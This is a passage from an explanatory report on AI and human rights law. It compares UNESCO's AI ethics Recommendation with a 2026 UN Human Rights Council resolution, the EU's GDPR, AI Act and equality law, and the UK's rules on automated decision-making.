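On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, adopted Resolution 63/15 on the implications of AI for human rights. Thirteen states from four of the UN's regions sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. Like the Recommendation, it isn't binding. The legal scholar Yuval Shany describes it in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (Institute for Ethics in AI) as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. Earlier resolutions in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025 dealt with new digital technologies in general.

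The link is documented here, since the preamble refers to UNESCO's work, but the Recommendation is only one of many sources. The preamble also refers to the two main human rights covenants, the UN's principles on business and human rights, the Global Digital Compact of 2024, a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the Council's earlier resolutions.

The resolution shares vocabulary with the Recommendation. In it, the states call for human dignity and human agency to remain central, and for "transparency and explainability", human oversight and effective remedies. "Transparency and explainability" is the name of a UNESCO principle, but the OECD's 2019 principles use the same heading, so the phrase alone is not evidence of UNESCO's influence. The resolution's concern for cultural diversity and for languages with little digital text is more typical of UNESCO, though not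 exclusive to it.

In the resolution's operative part, states reaffirm that international law applies to AI, from design to use. They call on one another to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, allowing for different national contexts and capacities. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

In *HRC63* (2026), a statement published by the Geneva-based International Service for Human Rights, civil society groups that follow the UN Human Rights Council welcomed the text's attention to economic and social rights and to AI's effects on the environment. They also noted that the states had acknowledged how unevenly AI's benefits are spread. But they wanted stronger language on how AI increases the risks for historically marginalised groups, and regretted that the text did not do enough to address surveillance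 or freedom of assembly and association.

| | Recommendation (2021) | Council of Europe convention (2024) | Resolution 63/15 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding on states that ratify it | Not binding |
| Private companies | Ethical guidance | Each state decides how to address their risks | Call for checks on human rights risks |
| Non-discrimination | "All reasonable efforts" against biased outcomes | Duty to adopt or maintain measures | Recognised as a right at risk |
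| Surveillance | AI "should not be used" for mass surveillance | Condemned in the preamble if unlawful; exemption for national security | Not sufficiently addressed, according to ISHR |

The bottom row of the table is the most informative. If the sentence on mass surveillance had become a common standard since 2021, one would expect the UN's main human rights body to repeat it five years later. Most of the states on the Human Rights Council in 2026 had adopted the sentence at UNESCO, but they evidently didn't feel obliged to repeat it with the same force.

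### The forum in Riyadh

UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI brings together ministers, companies and researchers. According to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, its purpose is to advance the Recommendation in all member states. The Czech Republic hosted the first in 2022, followed by Slovenia in 2024 and Thailand in 2025. The forums let governments compare their experiences, and in Thailand countries reviewed assessments that others had completed. Such reviews are useful because officials are more likely to admit a weakness to colleagues who share it.

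UNESCO co-hosted the fourth forum in Riyadh in September 2026 with the Saudi Data and AI Authority and a Saudi research centre on AI ethics. IRCAI's call for research papers, *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), described the Recommendation's fifth anniversary as an occasion to take stock of progress in different regions.

At the opening of the Riyadh forum, Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said that AI was advancing at "unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace" (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). The head of the Saudi authority, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, wanted countries to share common principles and tailor their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. His position is close to paragraph 65 of the Recommendation, but omits its reminder that human rights take precedence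 over local customs.

The choice of host is open to objection because Saudi Arabia imprisons people for what they write online. The documented criticism of Riyadh as a venue concerns an earlier UN event, the Internet Governance Forum of December 2024. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that after one of its researchers, Joey Shea, named detained Saudi activists in a workshop there, UN officials told her that the host government had complained and wanted the UN to revoke her badge, though she kept it. The officials mentioned a video that Human Rights Watch had posted about Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher whom a Saudi court sentenced to death in 2023 over his posts online. His sentence was later reduced to a long prison term.

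In Eco-Business' *Cradle of freedom?*, a report on the 2024 event, the UN's organisers said that critics' concerns "have been heard" and that the ban on personal attacks was meant to allow a safe exchange of views. Human Rights Watch replied that naming a prisoner attacks nobody, and that Shea had not mentioned which governments held the people she named. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument, because a rule against insults that can be used to stop someone from naming a prisoner protects the host more than the speakers.

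Anyone who wanted to discuss paragraph 26 in Riyadh using local examples would face the same difficulty. One argument for going anyway is that a forum held only in countries with good records would reach few of the officials who most need to hear the criticism, but this depends on people being free to voice it. Before the event, *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum*, an article in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, presented the forum as a reflection of "growing international confidence" in the kingdom. Hosting brings that kind of benefit whether or not the host changes anything.

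### The United States returns and leaves again

The United States left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, and stopped paying its dues in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. It withdrew again at the end of 2018, so it only observed the negotiations on the Recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023, and the Biden administration gave the setting of rules on AI as one reason to be a member.

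On 22 July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from UNESCO again, citing Palestine's membership and what it called UNESCO's promotion of divisive social and cultural causes. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States remains a member until the end of 2026. Two months after the announcement, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

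The US withdrawal from UNESCO changes little legally. The Recommendation was already voluntary for the United States, and from January 2027 the country will no longer have to report to UNESCO. The withdrawal should also have little financial effect on the readiness assessments, because other donors pay for most of them. American companies that signed UNESCO's agreement in 2024 can still follow it.

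The political loss is larger. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, will have been a member for about three and a half years since 2021, and will have spent the last year and a half of that time in the process of leaving. A government in Senegal can still use the Recommendation to improve its own purchases of AI systems, but it will have a harder time persuading an American developer that the developer's own government accepts the standard in the text.

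## How does EU law compare?

EU law turns much of what governments agreed at UNESCO on privacy, transparency and discrimination into duties that regulators and courts enforce. Its rules on personal data are more precise than the Recommendation's, and people can sue over violations. Its duties to tell people about AI and to test for bias cover fewer systems than the Recommendation does, and the most important of them don't apply until 2 December 2027.

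Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, a commentary on the EU's AI Act, points out that regulators elsewhere have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

### Three sets of rules and their enforcers

| Rules | What they cover | Who enforces them | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 2018 | Personal data | National data protection authorities and courts | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
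| AI Act, in stages since 2025 | AI systems, according to their risk | National market surveillance authorities and the European Commission's AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Equality directives, 2000 to 2006 | Unequal treatment on listed grounds | National courts, with help from equality bodies | None at EU level; national law sets the penalties |

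The GDPR and the AI Act apply directly in all 27 member states, while each state has to turn a directive into national law. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour there.

Unlike the Recommendation, the AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. The duties depend on the risk:

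- **Unacceptable risk:** the EU bans the practice, as with social scoring.
- **High risk:** providers and deployers have duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. This class includes software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates borrowers.
- **Limited risk:** people have to be told about the AI, for example when they talk to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk:** there are no new duties, as for a spam filter.

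The AI Act's highest fines are for banned practices. For most other violations, the limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, except that small firms face the lower of the two.

The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", a much stronger requirement than paragraph 73 of the Recommendation, which does not define independence. In 2014, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early.

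EU law is binding, but it is harder to enforce against organisations with little business or few assets in Europe. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have each fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search database from photos on the web, between €20 million and €30.5 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it, so the authorities have struggled to collect the fines.

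### What applies in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two "digital omnibus" laws, each amending several existing laws. The one that changed the AI Act is now in force, while the one that would change the GDPR is still under negotiation.

The European Union adopted the AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which would have applied from 2 August 2026.

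| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; fines for breaking the bans |
| 27 July 2026 | A wider permission to use sensitive data in testing for bias |
| 2 August 2026 | Notices about chatbots and deepfakes, and most other provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market |
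| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, loans, public benefits and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The EU said it needed the delay because many states had not set up their supervisory authorities and the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

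The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has only delayed the problem. She is right that companies will still face similar costs later. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimates the extra cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each.

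But a delay of 16 months is a real loss for someone whose job application is rejected by a program, and in many cases the delay will be longer. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new deadline is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, and the provider can keep selling new copies. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and change little afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

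### Personal data

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to process personal data: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Paragraph 33 of the Recommendation leaves it unclear whether consent is always necessary, but under the GDPR it is not. For example, a company can train a model on personal data without consent if its legitimate interest passes the balancing test.

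UNESCO's text is stricter than the GDPR on health care, where paragraph 123 calls for informed consent without exception. Under the GDPR, a hospital can rely instead on a law that permits medical research with safeguards. The GDPR also doesn't protect the data of the dead.

The two texts also define sensitive data differently. The GDPR bars organisations from using data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, genetics, health, sex life or sexual orientation, or biometric data that identify someone, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Age, gender and language are sensitive under paragraph 74 of the Recommendation but not under the GDPR. The GDPR does protect data on trade union membership and sex life, which delegates removed from UNESCO's list.

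The GDPR's shorter list is easier to apply, but the EU Court of Justice reads it broadly. In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish their partners' names online. The Court held that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as using sensitive data.

Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to answer an erasure request. The GDPR lists the exceptions, such as freedom of expression and legal claims, while paragraph 73 of the Recommendation refers only to "certain circumstances". Neither text mentions the weights of a trained model, but the EU's data protection authorities addressed them in a joint opinion in December 2024. They consider a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, given the means that someone might reasonably use. If a developer trained a model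 unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to delete the data or, as a last resort, the model.

This is closer to the strict reading of "erase" than to the lenient one. A model would fail the test if a researcher could recover the senders of the Enron emails from it, or if unlearning had only hidden the data. The GDPR also applies when a chatbot guesses Maria Rossi's address correctly. The company is still using information about her, and she can object to that even when there is no stored record to delete.

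The GDPR requires an impact assessment if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the organisation can't reduce a high risk, it has to consult the authority before it starts, which the Recommendation doesn't require. The bus company that tracks passengers' phones would probably need an assessment, but a narrower one than the Recommendation calls for, because it could leave out the effect on its drivers' shifts.

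### Social scoring, surveillance and the police

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, several of which overlap with UNESCO's sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance.

The AI Act defines social scoring as rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated setting, unjustified, or out of proportion to what they did. It bans the practice for companies as well as governments. A city that lowered residents' scores for jaywalking and then refused their children nursery places would break the law, because jaywalking has nothing to do with nurseries. A bank could still rate customers on how they have repaid loans.

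The definition doesn't make clear whether it covers schemes that only give rewards. Other EU law is clearer about the bank that looks at a customer's friends. Under consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026, lenders may not use social networks as a source when they assess a borrower.

The AI Act contains no general ban on mass surveillance. It bans particular techniques instead:

- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
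- using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- identifying people by their faces or other biometric features in public places in real time, for police purposes

The last ban has three exceptions. It does not apply when police are searching for missing people or the victims of certain crimes, such as abduction. It also does not apply when they are acting against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or when they are looking for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

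Each of these uses is legal only if national law allows it, and a state can choose to allow none. A court or an independent authority has to approve each search beforehand. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but have to apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they have to stop and delete the results.

Under EU law, a city that wants face-recognition cameras in its railway stations to find missing children could use them only for police searches, each separately approved and limited in time and place. Paragraph 11 of the Recommendation would require the city to weigh necessity and proportionality, but EU legislators have done much of that weighing in advance. The EU rule is more permissive than UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance if every scan of a crowd counts as mass surveillance, but it is far more useful to a judge.

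The ban also covers only "real-time" identification, so it does not apply when police search recorded footage for a face, even an hour later. The AI Act treats such searches as a high-risk use that needs approval within 48 hours, but that duty starts only in December 2027. Until then, the main limit is a 2016 directive on police data, which allows these searches only when strictly necessary. Shops fall outside the police ban, but the GDPR restricts their use of biometric data. The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona paid a fine of about €2.5 million in 2021 after scanning customers' faces to find people whom courts had banned from its stores.

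The largest gap is national security, which the AI Act excludes. The EU Court of Justice provides some protection by barring states from requiring phone companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data as a routine measure against crime. But the Court allows this for a limited time when there is a genuine and serious threat to national security. UNESCO's sentence on surveillance has no exception for intelligence services, but no court enforces it.

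### Two rulings on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law permits it or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

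In 2023 the EU Court of Justice partly closed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to create. After a lender refused her a loan, a German woman asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

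The Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for explaining the result, because the agency would claim that it hadn't made the decision and the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning should apply to a program that ranks secondary school applicants if the official nearly always follows the ranking. How heavily a lender must rely on a score to meet this test remains uncertain. The rule may not cover a bank that weighs the score against payslips and a conversation.

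The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court explained what this means in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form that she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

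This is a counterfactual, like telling Ana that an income of £2,400 a month would have got her the loan. The ruling doesn't settle which counterfactual to choose when there are several. But because of the word "actually", a lender that forwards a language model's account of its own reasoning would not comply if the account left out the factor that changed the decision, as such accounts often do.

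Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that companies cannot automatically refuse disclosure on this ground, and that national law cannot let them. The company has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A similar rule would have answered much of Singapore's objection to UNESCO's clause on code and datasets.

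### Notices and explanations under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that talk to people so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them, and those that use permitted emotion-recognition systems must tell the people exposed to them. Under paragraph 127 of the Recommendation, users should also be able to refuse to deal with an AI system and ask for a person. The AI Act does not include this right, although other EU rules give it to customers who buy financial services online.

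The GDPR requires organisations to disclose automated decisions unprompted only where Article 22 applies. From December 2027, the AI Act will go further by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or assists in decisions about them. Paragraph 38 of the Recommendation is broader still, because it isn't limited to high-risk fields.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person made with the software's help. The omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, and systems already on the market are exempt until their design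 changes. A rejected job applicant who relied on Article 86 today would therefore probably lose.

### Discrimination: a closed list of grounds

EU equality law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. Unlike the Recommendation, it has a test for justifying a neutral-looking rule. The rule must serve a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The warehouse that prefers applicants who have never taken a career break would have to show that no fairer way of finding reliable staff would work.

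Judges can't add to the grounds of discrimination listed in the directives. In 2006 the EU Court of Justice refused to treat sickness as a ground in itself. The scope of protection also depends on the ground.

| Ground | Jobs, under the directives | Services such as loans, under the directives | The Recommendation's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Protected | Protected | Included |
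| Sex | Protected | Protected | Included as gender |
| Age, disability, religion | Protected | Not protected | Included |
| Sexual orientation | Protected | Not protected | Not included |
| Language, political opinion, social origin | Not protected | Not protected | Included |

If a bank's software rejects older customers, the directives don't protect them, though national law may. The Commission proposed to extend the protection in 2008, but governments failed to agree for more than fifteen years. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on an open list of grounds that includes language, property and sexual orientation, but it mainly binds EU institutions and states when they apply EU law.

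Within these limits, the case law applies surprisingly well to software. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up, out of reach, in a mostly Roma district, and at normal height elsewhere. In 2015 the Court held that this could be discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, even though the rule applied to a place and the woman who complained was not Roma herself. The same reasoning could apply to a lender that uses postcodes in a segregated city. Accurate prediction is not always a defence. Since 2012 insurers have not been allowed to charge women and men different premiums, however well sex predicts claims.

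The Court has also made discrimination easier to prove for a rejected applicant, who sees only her own letter. Once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, women earned less on average under an opaque pay system, and the Court held that the employer had to prove the system fair. The same logic would put the burden of proof on an employer whose hiring software is opaque, though the applicant would first need statistics.

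### Testing for bias with sensitive data

From December 2027 the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Providers will have to look for and address biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights. This is much firmer than UNESCO's "all reasonable efforts", but neither text defines fairness. The missing technical standards may eventually settle which measures to report.

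The AI Act addresses the conflict between privacy and checking for bias, which the Recommendation leaves open. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed providers and deployers of any AI system to use sensitive data to detect and correct serious biases, where this is strictly necessary. Previously, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. In January, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" requirement, the National Law Review reported, and legislators kept it.

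Organisations may use real sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, won't do. A lender therefore probably has to use invented applications to test how its software reacts to religion, but it can use real records to measure wrongful refusals. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The permission doesn't require anyone outside the high-risk class to test for bias.

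One condition, that no other party may receive or access the data, could get in the way of good practice. Read literally, it excludes the outside auditor whom the lender's customers would have most reason to trust. An independent body could still collect the data itself, with people's explicit consent.

Some deployers will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess borrowers or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe who might be harmed, how staff will supervise the system and what they will do if things go wrong. Public authorities will have to publish a summary. An ordinary employer doesn't have to carry out the assessment, even if its software rejects thousands of applicants. The omnibus lets organisations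 reuse parts of their data protection assessment, which saves work but may encourage them to treat discrimination as a privacy question.

The omnibus also changed how equality bodies obtain a provider's documents under the AI Act. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which has to get the documents if it doesn't have them. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. The change probably slows investigations by bodies without such powers.

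### What the EU is still negotiating

The other omnibus would amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. It also wanted to loosen Article 22, so that companies could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

National ministers agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, written for an association of privacy professionals. They also supported letting companies use sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards. A draft from early that year had already dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment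 of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

Final talks can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) cites a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data to defend their rights at work. Until the EU adopts the law, the current GDPR and the two court rulings apply in full.

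### AlgorithmWatch's complaint about the draft AI Act

In December 2021 AlgorithmWatch praised three things in UNESCO's text that it found lacking in the Commission's draft AI Act: AI development that conserves resources, a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, and rights for the people affected. The EU has since addressed some of these more fully than others.

The EU's AI Act improved most on rights between its 2021 draft and its adoption. The adopted law gives affected people a right to complain and a right to an explanation, neither of which was in the draft, although most of the practical effect is still to come.

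Legislators extended the 2021 draft's ban on social scoring to companies and added bans on scraping facial images and on sorting people by biometric data. But the draft excluded only military systems, while the final Act also excludes those used for national security. AlgorithmWatch would therefore have more to criticise on this point now than it did in 2021.

The EU did least on resource use. The AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, and it encourages voluntary codes on sustainability, but it does not require any provider to use less energy. Paragraph 31 of the Recommendation calls more broadly for continuous assessment of AI's environmental effects, but this is not binding.

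### What each covers that the other does not

Unlike the Recommendation, EU law provides deadlines for answers, a reversed burden of proof, compensation, fines and a court whose rulings bind every member state. It also regulates matters that the Recommendation barely covers, such as who may search a crowd for a suspect and what a provider must document before selling a system.

The Recommendation covers decisions that EU law does not regulate, including many that AI informs outside the high-risk fields. Its list of protected grounds applies to every area of life, so an older borrower can cite it where the directives do not protect her, if only as an argument. It also recommends government measures that a law on products and data was not designed to deliver: local-language content, gender action plans, respect for Indigenous Peoples' control of their data, and help from rich countries for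 poor ones. A farmer in Senegal whose planting app was trained on data from the wrong region gains little from the AI Act unless the app's developer also sells in Europe.

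## How does the UK approach compare?

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. It relies on existing regulators, general laws about personal data and equality, and five non-binding principles. British equality law protects more people than the EU's directives do, because it also covers older, disabled and gay customers. The UK is now more lenient than the EU on automated decisions, as organisations have had much more freedom since February 2026 to let software make decisions about people on its own.

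The government had not introduced an AI bill by early December 2026. Ministers want an international agreement first.

### Five principles without a statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out the UK approach in March 2023 in a white paper (a formal statement of policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable, be as transparent and explainable as the situation requires, and treat people fairly. Organisations should be accountable for the systems they use, and people should be able to contest a harmful outcome and obtain redress.

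These principles are not in any act of Parliament, so a regulator that ignores them does not break the law. The ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to take the principles into account, but they left office in July 2024 without doing so.

When a bank uses software to refuse loans, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how it treats its customers, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) supervises how it uses their data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) monitors whether it discriminates. Each applies its own statute, and the five principles are meant to keep them consistent. Recruitment agencies have no equivalent of the financial regulator, so if one rejects applicants with the same kind of software, only the ICO and the EHRC are likely to get involved.

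The case for this arrangement was mainly economic. Ministers announced the white paper in *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, saying they wanted to build public trust and make it easier for companies to innovate and create jobs. In its reply to the public consultation, the UK government added that an "agile, sector-based approach" let regulators tailor their measures to the risks in each part of the economy.

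The UK joined in adopting UNESCO's ten principles sixteen months before the white paper, although it would have preferred different wording on privacy. Several of those principles have no counterpart in the white paper.

| UNESCO principle | Closest UK principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Safety, security and robustness, in part | The UK has no test of whether to use AI at all |
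| Safety and security | Safety, security and robustness | Little |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness | The UK adds fair markets and omits access to AI |
| Sustainability | None | The white paper expressly leaves it to other policies |
| Privacy and data protection | None | The UK relies on its data protection law |
| Human oversight | Accountability and governance, in part | The UK doesn't reserve any decision for humans |
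| Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability | Little |
| Responsibility and accountability | Accountability and governance | Little |
| Awareness and literacy | None | The UK treats it as a matter for education policy |
| Multi-stakeholder governance | None | The UK consults on policy but has no such principle |

Contestability is the one subject to which the UK gave more prominence. UNESCO's member states dealt with it inside the transparency and fairness principles.

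The omission of privacy matters less than it seems, because the UK has a data protection statute with fines. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had a better complaint. According to Computer Weekly, it told the government that fairness "does not cover the full and broad range of human rights" and that the white paper hardly mentioned equality. The white paper also omitted the equality duty that binds the regulators.

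### Is there an AI bill?

Labour promised in 2024 to introduce legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but no such bill followed. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority. It made little progress and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026.

Pressure for a statute grew that autumn. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of twelve MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the law. There was no power to stop a dangerous system, for example, and incident reports were not mandatory.

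Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before a national law. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, during the UK's presidency. The government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

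*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript of an exchange in which Burnham responded to a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The letter warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham offered four principles: human control of AI, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". By transparency he meant that developers should report risks and incidents, which would not help a rejected job applicant find out the reasons for the decision. None of the four principles is about privacy or discrimination.

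*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham acknowledged that the bill doesn't cover the wider problems of AI.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was more sceptical of legislation on 6 December. He argued that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also rejected compulsory outside testing before a model's release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This doesn't quite contradict the proposed clause, because a government can have the power to test models without requiring a test before every release. But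 his position leaves Burnham's "independent verification" dependent on companies' consent, at least until other countries agree to something firmer.

### Automated decisions after the Data (Use and Access) Act

When the UK left the EU, it kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as domestic law, known as the UK GDPR. The two versions were almost identical until Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 80 of that act, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the section does not apply to earlier decisions.

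| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People have a right not to face a significant decision by software alone | Organisations may make such decisions |
| When it is lawful | Only if necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | On almost any legal basis, including a company's legitimate interests |
| If the decision uses sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest |
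| Safeguards | Depend on the exception used | The same four in every case |

Refusing someone a loan or a job counts as a significant decision. If a supermarket chain receives 5,000 applications for 50 jobs and wants software to reject most of them, in the EU it has to show that deciding by software alone is necessary for offering the contract. That is hard to do if recruiters could read the applications in a few weeks. In the UK, the chain can rely on its interest in saving time, provided that the applicants' interests don't outweigh the chain's.

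The stricter rule still applies if the decision is based even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. It can be hard to know when that happens. For example, an application may mention a wheelchair basketball club, and the chain may not know whether its software has learned to score such applications lower.

The organisation must always provide four safeguards. It has to:

- give the person information about the decision
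- let the person put their case
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest the decision

This comes close to meeting paragraph 38 of the Recommendation, with one large gap. The safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, whereas paragraph 38 also covers decisions that an algorithm informed. A recruiter who spends ten seconds approving each rejection is probably not meaningfully involved, so the safeguards would apply. But if the recruiter reads the application and sometimes disagrees with the software, that is meaningful involvement, and the applicant has none of the four safeguards.

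Article 22D lets ministers change by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement in a decision. British judges may consider the EU Court of Justice's rulings in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases but don't have to follow them, because the rulings date from after 2020. A British credit agency could still argue, as SCHUFA did unsuccessfully, that it only supplies a score and the lender decides.

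The government describes the result as "a more permissive framework" in its guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, calls these changes the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. They include more freedom to reuse personal data for training AI, which appears to be in tension with paragraph 33 of the Recommendation, which ties the use of data to a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis.

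Since 19 June 2026, every organisation has also had to operate a data protection complaints procedure and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

### What the ICO expects

The ICO published its first interpretation of the new rules on 31 March 2026, in the draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It thinks Parliament has replaced a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The person affected has to bring the challenge, so the right's usefulness depends heavily on how much the organisation tells them, and the statute doesn't specify how much detail to give.

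The guidance is meant to supply that detail. According to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), it explains what counts as a solely automated decision, which legal basis suits which case, and what each of the four safeguards means. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the guidance is long and complicated, partly because organisations have to follow different rules when they use sensitive data.

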